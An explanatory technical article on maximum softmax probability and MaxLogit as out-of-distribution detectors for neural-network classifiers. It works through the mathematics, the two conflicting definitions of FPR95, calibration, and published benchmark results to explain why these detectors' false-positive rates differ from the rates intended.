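# Maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit as out-of-distribution detectors, and why they miss their false-positive rates

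## Classifier scores, alarms and false positives

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that are unlike its training data. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which are programs, now usually neural networks, that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. A dog-breed classifier given a photograph of a bicycle still returns a breed, because its list contains only breeds. A detector running alongside the classifier should raise an alarm for the bicycle. Depending on the application, the alarm then sends the input to a person, puts a machine into a safe state or withholds the answer.

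Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and MaxLogit are the two simplest detectors of this kind. Each takes a single number from the classifier's output and raises an alarm when that number is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a baseline for later methods. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) proposed MaxLogit for problems with hundreds of classes. Both detectors also raise false positives, which are alarms on in-distribution inputs, and can do so more often than the engineer who set the threshold intended.

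### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, the logit. A larger logit means that the network favours that class more strongly, but logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the list of logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With $K$ classes and logits $o_1, \dots, o_K$, the softmax output for class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{o_c}}.$$

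Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and foxes gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the softmax outputs, which are 0.844 for dog, 0.114 for cat and 0.042 for fox. The MSP score is the largest softmax output, 0.844, and the MaxLogit score is the largest logit, 4.

Because the exponential grows fast, small changes in the logits can change the softmax outputs considerably, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. If the cat logit in the example rises from 2 to 3, the output for dog falls from 0.844 to 0.705. The outputs are positive and sum to one, like probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right 84.4% of the time when it outputs 0.844.

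### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, formally defines test data as OOD when the joint distribution of their inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ differs from that of the training data. The true distribution is unknown, so experimenters use datasets as stand-ins. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for instance, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They treated the held-out test images as in-distribution, and pictures of scenes from another dataset and random noise as OOD.

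The formal definition covers a great many changes, and papers that speak of "distribution shift" may mean quite different ones.

OOD detectors for image classification usually target new classes, a change called semantic shift. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any class the classifier knows. Its in-distribution data come from ImageNet-1K, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. These include sea lions but not fur seals, so a photograph of a Galápagos fur seal is OOD no matter how much the animal looks like a sea lion.

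Known classes can also change in appearance, which the literature calls covariate shift. The input distribution $P(X)$ changes, while the relation between input and label $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. By the formal definition, a detector should raise an alarm for a car photographed in the dark, since the training data contained no such pictures. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detector for new classes, treats the same picture as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to recognise the car anyway, so the alarm is a false positive under its definition.

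Another kind of shift is any change that harms performance. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* conflates this with the formal definition by claiming that the model performs poorly whenever the distributions differ. That is too strong as a general rule, because a classifier may recognise a car at night and get an ordinary daytime picture wrong. *TrustLoRA* (2025) separates the two aims more carefully. OOD detection in its usual form rejects inputs from new classes and accepts misclassified inputs from known classes, whereas failure detection tries to accept only inputs that the classifier gets right. The corresponding idea for a robot is a task-relevant shift, a change of distribution that makes the robot's expected performance worse. New wallpaper in a corridor changes the camera images but may leave the robot's path as good as before, whereas a new obstacle may make the path worse even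 if it looks familiar.

Below, OOD means "not drawn from the training distribution", unless a study uses a narrower definition. Neighbouring fields have their own names for much the same problem. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields had developed separately despite how much they share. They list MSP under OOD detection and a maximum-logit score under open-set recognition, although the two scores serve the same purpose.

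### A score, a threshold and four outcomes

A detector of this type consists of a score function $S(x)$, which should be higher for in-distribution inputs than for OOD ones, and a threshold $\tau$, which the engineer usually picks using in-distribution data. The detector raises an alarm if $S(x) < \tau$ and passes the input otherwise. Since an input is either in-distribution or OOD, there are four possible outcomes.

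| | Alarm: score below threshold | No alarm: score at or above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution input** | False positive | Correct acceptance |
| **OOD input** | Correct detection | Miss |

The false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that do not. Raising the threshold can add alarms but cannot remove any, so the false-positive rate rises or stays the same, and the miss rate falls or stays the same.

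Each rate has its own denominator, which makes the rates more informative than accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but misses every OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this as their reason for not comparing detectors by accuracy. The false-positive rate also differs from the share of alarms that are false. At a false-positive rate of 5%, about 50 of the 990 ordinary inputs would raise an alarm, against at most 10 OOD inputs, so most alarms would be false.

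The false-positive rate depends only on the score, the threshold and the in-distribution data. The miss rate depends on which OOD inputs the detector receives, and can vary widely. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied MSP to a vision transformer (a common type of image network), with a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images. The detector missed 7.1% of their 56 pictures of gramophones, a class outside ImageNet-1K, and all 91 of their pictures of Galápagos fur seals.

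### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

Research papers seldom report a detector's behaviour at one threshold that somebody means to use. They mostly report two summary figures, AUROC and FPR95.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each point on this curve belongs to one threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. An uninformative score gets 50%, and one that separates the two groups completely gets 100%.

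Suppose four in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.99, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.61, and three OOD inputs have scores of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.40. The in-distribution input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, the exceptions being 0.88 and 0.61 against 0.90, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 83%. AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, which does not determine how often an alarm will go off. If inputs scoring below the threshold raise an alarm, a threshold of 0.50 gives no false positives and two misses, while a threshold of 0.92 gives two false positives and no misses, with the same AUROC.

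Defining a true-positive rate requires choosing which group is "positive", but the choice does not affect AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel show this by letting $S$ be the score of an ordinary input and $E$ the score of an abnormal one. Since $P(S > E) = P(-E > -S)$, swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged.

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, so the kind of error it measures depends on which class is treated as positive. If in-distribution inputs are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector misses. If out-of-distribution inputs are the positive class, it is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags.

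Hendrycks and colleagues treat anomalies as positive. They do not quite declare it, but they describe FPR95 as the number of false alarms that a detector must produce to reach a desired recall, and recall here is the share of anomalies it catches. The threshold goes wherever it must for 95% of OOD inputs to raise an alarm, and the figure reported is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise one too:

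$$P_{\text{out}}(S < \tau) = 0.95, \qquad \text{FPR95} = P_{\text{in}}(S < \tau).$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that pass with them:

$$P_{\text{in}}(S \ge \tau) = 0.95, \qquad \text{FPR95} = P_{\text{out}}(S \ge \tau).$$

The two rules give different false-positive rates on the toy scores. With so few inputs, 100% replaces 95% in both rules. The first rule needs a threshold just above 0.90 to catch all three OOD inputs, and two of the four in-distribution inputs then raise an alarm, so the rate is 50%. The second rule needs a threshold of 0.61 to accept all four in-distribution inputs, and one of the three OOD inputs then passes, so the rate is 33%.

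Published FPR95 figures also differ in what they measure. For MSP on a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) trained on ImageNet-1K, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 41.3%, and Bitterwolf and colleagues report an average of 72.4%. These numbers cannot be compared, because the first is the share of ordinary images that the detector flagged and the second is the share of new-class images that it let through. The OOD test images also differed.

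Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed that papers switch between the two readings of FPR95 without saying so, even when they cite one another. They proposed separate names, FPR95<sub>ID</sub> and FPR95<sub>OOD</sub>, after the group that counts as positive. The reading that counts in-distribution inputs as positive goes back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and was still used in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines FPR95 as the proportion of OOD inputs that a detector takes for in-distribution, but then says that it reveals a tendency to "false alarms". An OOD input taken for in-distribution raises no alarm, so FPR95 as the survey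 defines it is a rate of misses.

As Bitterwolf and colleagues read FPR95, the false-alarm rate is 5% because the threshold was set to make it 5%. That rate is an assumption of the calculation, so a low FPR95 in this sense is no evidence that the detector's false-alarm rate will stay at 5% on fresh data.

Both readings also depend on correct labels for the test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each of several supposedly OOD test sets and found that 59.5% of the Places pictures contained an object from an ImageNet-1K class. In one picture of a desert road, a strong network recognised a roadside pole, which is a known class, and gave the image a high MSP score. The benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker network missed the pole and gave a low score, which the benchmark counted as a correct detection.

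From here on, "false positive" means an alarm on an in-distribution input, as in the table of outcomes. Under this definition, the FPR95 that Bitterwolf and colleagues use is a miss rate at a 5% false-positive rate, while the FPR95 that Hendrycks and colleagues use is a false-positive rate at a 5% miss rate.

The nominal rate is the false-positive rate that an engineer meant the threshold to give. For a machine that stops or hands over control at every alarm, it is also the expected rate of needless interruptions. If the nominal rate is 5% and the actual rate is 15%, the machine makes three times as many needless interruptions as its designers planned for.

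## What the maximum softmax probability measures

Let $k$ be the class with the largest logit for an input $x$. Dividing the top and bottom of that class's softmax fraction by $e^{o_k}$ gives the MSP score in a form that is easier to interpret:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq k} e^{-(o_k - o_c)}}.$$

This expression depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. If every gap is wide, the sum is close to zero and the MSP is close to 1. If all $K$ logits are equal, the MSP is at its minimum, $1/K$.

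Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the MSP, unchanged. The dog photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 has gaps of 2 and 3 and an MSP of 0.844. An image with logits 14, 12 and 11 has the same MSP, and so does one with logits −6, −8 and −9. Multiplying the logits does change the MSP. Doubling the dog photograph's logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises it to 0.980, and halving them lowers it to 0.629, although dog, cat and fox stay in the same order. MSP therefore measures how far the top class leads the other classes and does not measure how high the top logit is.

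### The experiments behind the baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP for detecting both inputs that a classifier gets wrong and OOD inputs. They trained classifiers for images, text and speech, ran them on test data and on OOD data, and used AUROC to measure how well MSP separated the two groups. They trained one image classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its OOD inputs included random noise and notMNIST, a set of typeface characters. For text, they trained a network to label each word of *Wall Street Journal* articles with its part of speech, then tested it on tweets and weblogs.

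| In-distribution | OOD | AUROC | Mean MSP of the OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Newswire words | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire words | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

MSP separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SUN scenes well, but on weblogs it did not do much better than chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to weblogs being closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and they note that the weblog data is unusually close to the training distribution.

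The MNIST network gave Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%, even though the noise contains no digit. Detection still worked fairly well because real digits usually scored higher. On a different task, weblog words had nearly the same average MSP as the noise but a far worse AUROC, so an MSP of 0.9 does not mean the same thing in every task. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that MSP is useful for ranking inputs, because OOD and misclassified inputs tend to score lower than correctly classified ones, but that the value on its own is a poor measure of confidence.

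The low scores of misclassified inputs can cause false positives in OOD detection. The CIFAR-10 photographs that the network got wrong had an average MSP of 80%, not far above the 72% average for the SUN scenes. Flagging such a photograph catches a classification error but still counts as a false positive. The published AUROCs may understate this overlap. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe their in-distribution group as all the test examples in one place and as the correctly classified ones in another, and leaving out the errors would remove many of the lowest-scoring in-distribution inputs.

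Inputs can also differ from the training data and still be easy to classify. In one of the speech experiments, a network classified the speech sound in each short slice of a recording, with an error rate of 29.69% on the ordinary test data and an average of 30.43% on distorted data. MSP separated ordinary recordings from noisy ones with an AUROC of 94% when the noise was babble, but only 70% for car noise and 68% for restaurant noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that the softmax outputs alone did not give useful detection because the distortion hardly degraded the classification. A change in the input lowers MSP only if it narrows the gaps between the logits.

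### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A low MSP can come from ambiguity, where two or more known classes fit the input, or from unfamiliarity, where no known class fits. For a digit classifier, a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and a picture of clothing is unfamiliar (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*). Doubt due to overlapping classes is called aleatoric uncertainty, and doubt due to missing knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

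Suppose the network gives the halfway shape a logit of 8 for the digit 1, 8 for the digit 7 and 0 for the other eight digits. The 1 and the 7 share nearly all the probability, so the MSP is 0.50. If the network gives a picture of a shirt a logit of 2.2 for the digit 3 and 0 for the other nine, the 3 gets half the probability and the other nine digits split the rest, so the MSP is again 0.50. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags both pictures as out-of-distribution. This is correct for the shirt, but the halfway shape is a false positive if the training distribution includes such shapes. Probability can likewise spread over several similar ImageNet classes, or over several equally good actions of a robot, when the input is familiar.

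Comparing all ten softmax outputs, rather than only the maximum, would separate the two cases in this example, but not in general. If the shirt had logits of 3 for the digits 1 and 7 and −5 for the rest, the gaps between its logits would match those of the halfway shape, and so would all ten softmax outputs.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison on real networks. They built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST by adding ambiguous digits to the clean ones. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, and blended the codes of two MNIST digits to produce each ambiguous digit. They trained the classifiers on both clean and ambiguous digits, so both were in-distribution, and used clothing images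 from Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs.

This experiment used softmax entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes and tends to be high when MSP is low. Entropy separated the clean digits from the ambiguous ones, but on clothing it took arbitrary values that overlapped with the digits' values. The same picture could have low entropy in one network and high entropy in another trained on the same data. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) likewise found that MSP and other softmax scores detected ambiguous images well. Scores based on an input's distance from the training data instead detected OOD images and missed ambiguous ones.

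Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this a general objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier that has learned only to separate trucks from cars may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. MSP measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, and they argue that no adjustment to the score will make it measure whether the input came from a different distribution.

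One test used in-distribution ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had assigned several labels. MSP and similar scores separated these from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and several test sets, scores computed from the logits missed on average more than 60% of OOD images at a 5% false-positive rate.

MSP can still be useful even though the objection correctly describes what it measures. The figure of 0.6 applies to some of the hardest ordinary photographs, not to ImageNet as a whole, and Li and colleagues themselves call MSP highly competitive with later methods. Some failures also have a simpler cause, such as a flawed test protocol. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) treats the objection as complementary to its own findings, and it traced very poor results on one benchmark to a training class that was in the OOD set. Correcting the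 protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Pearce and colleagues ask why softmax scores detect unfamiliar images as well as they do. If the scores carried no information about unfamiliarity, their AUROC would be 50%, but on common image benchmarks it is between 75% and 99%. They attribute this to the network's last layers, which respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image seldom contains those features in the usual combinations, so the activations, the numbers from which the final layer computes the logits, tend to be smaller. Smaller activations shrink the gaps between the logits, which lowers the MSP. Trained networks do not always behave this way, and the MSP cannot distinguish a shirt from an ambiguous digit when both score low.

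### Calibrated class probabilities

One possible remedy is to correct the probabilities themselves. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions with an MSP of 0.8 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \text{MSP} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

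where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class and $Y$ the true one. They found that the neural networks of the time were mostly overconfident. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, confidence and accuracy differed by 16.5 percentage points on average.

Temperature scaling corrects most of this with a single number. It divides every logit by a temperature $T > 0$ before the softmax:

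$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i/T}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{o_c/T}}.$$

An engineer chooses the value of $T$ that makes the true labels of some held-out data most likely. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and lowers the MSP. At $T = 2$, the dog photograph's score drops from 0.844 to 0.629. The classifier's accuracy doesn't change, because the classes stay in the same order. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling cut the average discrepancy from 16.5 to 1.3 points. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) still describes it as the most popular method for calibrating classifiers.

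Temperature cannot reorder the classes for one input, but it can change how inputs rank against each other by MSP. An image with logits 20, 18 and 0 has an MSP of 0.881, below the 0.909 of an image with logits 3, 0 and 0. At $T = 2$ the scores are 0.731 and 0.691, so the first image now ranks higher. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN, an OOD detector that uses this effect. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) explain in *IGEOOD* that ODIN's simplest version is a softmax with a temperature. Changing the temperature also changes the scores of ordinary inputs, so a threshold chosen beforehand no longer gives the same false-positive rate.

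Even perfect calibration doesn't determine the false-positive rate, $P_{\text{in}}(\text{MSP} < \tau)$. Calibration describes how often the label is right at each level of MSP, whereas the false-positive rate depends on how many ordinary inputs have each level. For example, suppose one classifier gives every ordinary input an MSP of 0.80, and another gives half of them 0.98 and the other half 0.62. If both are perfectly calibrated, both are right 80% of the time. But with a threshold of 0.70, the first flags no ordinary inputs as out-of-distribution, and the second flags half of them.

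A calibrated MSP of 0.95 means that the predicted label has a 5% chance of being wrong, not that a threshold of 0.95 gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Plots of accuracy against confidence, the usual way to check calibration, don't show the false-positive rate either. As Guo and colleagues note, they leave out how many inputs fall at each level of confidence.

MSP scores differ greatly between tasks. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) report an average MSP of 0.991 on ordinary MNIST test digits and 0.751 on CIFAR-100 test photographs. These averages alone show that one threshold cannot suit both networks. A threshold of 0.9 would flag at most 10% of the digits, since no score can exceed 1, but at least 16% of the photographs, since no CIFAR-100 score can be below 0.01.

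The probability that a label is correct is different from the probability that the input is in-distribution. The softmax divides a total probability of one among the known classes, leaving none for the possibility that the input belongs to no known class. As Li and colleagues point out, calculating the probability that an input is OOD also requires knowing how likely that input is under the OOD distribution. In-distribution training data don't contain this information. Calibration also holds only for data like those used to fit the temperature. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under distribution shift.

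### High confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that, for a large class of networks, MSP approaches 1 along almost every direction leading away from the training data. These networks are built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant, $o_c(x) = v_c \cdot x + a_c$.

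Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_c \cdot x$ in that region. Its lead over any other class $c$ is

$$o_k(\alpha x) - o_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_c) \cdot x + (a_k - a_c).$$

The factor multiplying $\alpha$ is positive, so every gap grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases, and the MSP tends to 1. Temperature scaling divides the gaps by a fixed $T$, so the MSP still tends to 1, only more slowly.

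The proof requires that no two classes share a vector $v_c$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It also excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest $v_c \cdot x$. More importantly, the theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum.

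An experiment by Hein and colleagues suggests that random noise can still get a high MSP when its pixel values are within the permitted range. They multiplied the pixel values of noise images until the MSP reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. This pushed most of the images outside the permitted range. After they forced the pixels back into it, 98.7% of the images for MNIST and 99.9% for CIFAR-10 still had an MSP above 95%.

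Training can reduce this overconfidence. When Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to produce high confidence, the 99.9% figure fell to 3.4%. The average MSP on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show real objects from other classes, was still 0.764. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence.

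It is less clear how much the theorem explains in practice. Pearce and colleagues studied unfamiliar photographs with normal pixel values and found that this kind of extrapolation caused fewer detection failures than overlap did. Overlap occurs when the final layer represents OOD images and training images in much the same way.

Both mechanisms cause misses. An OOD input far from the training data can have a high MSP, in which case the detector misses it, but this doesn't affect the false-positive rate. False positives come from in-distribution inputs with small gaps between their logits, such as ambiguous digits, photographs that fit several labels and images that the classifier gets wrong.

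## What MaxLogit measures, and how it differs

An ambiguous digit gets a low MSP because two of its logits are close together. MaxLogit ignores the gaps between logits and uses only the height of the top one:

$$\text{MaxLogit}(x) = \max_c o_c.$$

The halfway digit has two logits of 8 and the rest 0, and the shirt has two logits of 3 and the rest −5. Their softmax outputs are identical, but their MaxLogit scores are 8 and 3, so a MaxLogit threshold of 5 passes the digit and flags the shirt.

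### How the two scores are related

Let $k$ be the class with the largest logit. Taking the logarithm of its softmax output gives

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = o_k - \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{o_c}.$$

Since $o_k$ is the MaxLogit score, moving the sum to the other side gives

$$\text{MaxLogit}(x) = \log \text{MSP}(x) + \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{o_c}.$$

The last term is the log-sum-exp of the logits, a smoothed version of their maximum. It always exceeds the top logit, by at most $\log K$, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. Its negative is the energy score, another well-known OOD detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) omits the minus sign so that a high value means in-distribution, as it does for the other two scores.

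The logarithm preserves order, so thresholding log MSP can flag exactly the same inputs as thresholding MSP. Any disagreement between MSP and MaxLogit therefore comes from the log-sum-exp term. Two inputs to a three-class classifier show how large the disagreement can be.

| Logits | MSP | log MSP | Log-sum-exp | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 1 | 0.62 | −0.47 | 10.47 | 10 |
| 2, −3, −3 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 2.01 | 2 |

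The detectors rank these inputs in opposite orders. With thresholds of 0.9 for MSP and 5 for MaxLogit, each flags the input that the other passes. The logits alone don't show which detector is right. MaxLogit is right if the top row comes from an ordinary photograph of a dog that could be either of two similar breeds, and the bottom row comes from a strange object that faintly resembles one class. MSP is right if the top row comes from an unknown animal that strongly resembles two known breeds, and the bottom row comes from a dim but ordinary photograph.

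Shijo and colleagues use the same algebra to compare MSP, MaxLogit and energy. The scores differ in how they depend on the logits of the classes below the top one. Raising the runner-up's logit in the top row from 9.5 to 10 lowers the MSP from 0.62 to 0.50, leaves MaxLogit at 10, and raises the log-sum-exp from 10.47 to 10.69. A strong runner-up therefore makes the input look less in-distribution under MSP and more in-distribution under energy, but has no effect under MaxLogit.

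### Why the level of a logit has no fixed meaning

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the true class has a high softmax output. For an input whose true class is $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -o_y + \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{o_c}.$$

Adding a constant $a$ to every logit leaves it unchanged:

$$-(o_y + a) + \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{o_c + a} = -o_y - a + a + \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{o_c} = L.$$

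The logits 10, 9.5 and 1 therefore have the same loss as 110, 109.5 and 101.

Adding 5 to every bias in a network's final layer raises every MaxLogit score by 5 but leaves the predictions, softmax outputs and MSP scores unchanged. MaxLogit's AUROC also stays the same, because the inputs keep their order, but a MaxLogit threshold that used to flag 5% of ordinary inputs will now flag fewer, and perhaps none. Separately trained networks can differ in both the level and the spread of their logits, so a MaxLogit threshold chosen for one network cannot be reused on another. MSP scores always lie between $1/K$ and 1, but the same MSP threshold can still give very different false-positive rates on two networks.

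The loss also stays the same if the constant differs from input to input. Subtracting 9 from the logits 10, 9.5 and 1 gives 1, 0.5 and −8. The MaxLogit score is now 1, which is below the 2 of the other input in the table, so the ranking has reversed without changing the loss. A real network can't shift each input's logits freely, since its final layer computes them all from the same activations. But cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between logits. If familiar inputs get higher top logits than unfamiliar ones, this is a by-product of the features the network has learned. For example, unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller activations.

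Temperature complicates MaxLogit less than it does MSP. Dividing all logits by $T$ divides every MaxLogit score by $T$, so the inputs stay in the same order, and dividing the threshold by $T$ as well means the detector flags exactly the same inputs.

### Similar classes in large datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit to avoid one kind of false positive. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, and a classifier can spread its probability over several of them when given an ordinary photograph. The MSP is then low because the exact class is hard to determine, even though the image is in-distribution.

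In a variation on the earlier example, a classifier with one dog class might give a photograph logits of 10 for dog and 1 for cat, for an MSP of 0.9999. If its designers split the dog class into two similar breeds with logits of 10 and 9.5, the MSP drops to 0.62 while MaxLogit stays at 10. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the number of classes does not affect the logits. Adding a class with a lower logit does leave MaxLogit unchanged if the other logits stay the same, but a network that learns more classes will also learn different logits.

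They compared the scores on two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet-1K and one on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes. The OOD inputs included random noise (Gaussian and Rademacher), computer-generated blobs, photographs of textures, and scenes. The false-positive rates below are measured at a 5% miss rate.

| In-distribution | OOD | False-positive rate, MSP | False-positive rate, MaxLogit | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit |
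|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Rademacher noise | 21% | 4% | 89% | 98% |
| ImageNet | Blobs | 26% | 32% | 80% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 68% | 56% | 80% | 87% |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes | 66% | 63% | 75% | 77% |
| ImageNet | Places365 scenes | 64% | 59% | 79% | 83% |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 10% | 6% | 93% | 96% |
| Places365 | Rademacher noise | 20% | 10% | 89% | 93% |
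| Places365 | Blobs | 59% | 6% | 72% | 98% |
| Places365 | Textures | 86% | 72% | 65% | 79% |
| Places365 | Places69 scenes | 88% | 89% | 61% | 64% |

MaxLogit did better in most rows, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the OOD set. The Blobs set accounts for much of the improvement on Places365, but on ImageNet it is the only set where MSP did better. The gain was small on Places69, which contains real scenes from classes outside Places365 and is perhaps the most realistic test in the table. The false-positive rates also remained very high. To catch 95% of the Places365 scenes, MaxLogit had to flag 59% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

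The published ImageNet averages are unreliable. The six AUROC rows for MSP average 83.8%, but the appendix lists their average as 85.2%. The main text of the 2022 conference version compares an MSP average that excludes Blobs with a MaxLogit average that includes it. MaxLogit's six rows average 87.3%, so its lead over MSP is about 3.5 points.

On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are distinct, the two scores performed almost equally, with an average AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit. This is consistent with the explanation based on similar classes, though CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ in image size and in other ways. To test the explanation more directly, Hendrycks and colleagues recorded the average softmax output for each predicted class, then scored new images by how far their softmax outputs were from the closest average. An image whose probability is spread over several breeds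 is not flagged if that spread is typical for one of those breeds. This method performed about as well as MaxLogit overall using only softmax outputs, so these outputs evidently contain useful information that is lost when only their maximum is kept.

Both scores performed poorly with still more classes. Hendrycks and colleagues collected Species, a dataset of photographs of over a thousand species absent from ImageNet-21K, which has about 22,000 classes. On three networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, average AUROCs were 54% to 55% for MSP and 62% to 63% for MaxLogit. On amphibians, MSP's AUROC was between 40% and 43%, which is worse than guessing, because the unknown amphibians tended to get higher MSP scores than ordinary images. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MaxLogit won on every test set, but their results for mammals show MSP slightly ahead on two of the three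 networks.

### Several labels in one image, and one label per pixel

Some classifiers can give a picture several labels at once. They turn each logit into a separate probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-o_c})$, so "dog" and "person" can both be near 1. A softmax over the same logits makes the probabilities sum to 1, so a picture that clearly shows both a dog and a person, with logits of 8 for each and much lower ones elsewhere, has an MSP of only about 0.50.

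Hendrycks and colleagues trained such classifiers on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, two sets of everyday photographs, and used 20 other classes as OOD inputs. On PASCAL VOC, the AUROC was 74.2% for MSP and 90.9% for MaxLogit, and the false-positive rate at a 5% miss rate was 82.3% for MSP and 35.6% for MaxLogit. On MS-COCO, the AUROC was 70.7% for MSP and 90.3% for MaxLogit.

These gains are larger than the average gain on ImageNet or Places365, but they come from comparing MaxLogit with MSP, which here applies softmax to a classifier that was never trained with it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this application naive. The sigmoid also gives the logits a fixed zero point, because a logit of 0 always means a probability of 0.5, so adding a constant to every logit would change the sigmoid loss. MaxLogit ranks images here exactly as the largest sigmoid probability does, so it is the natural counterpart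 of MSP.

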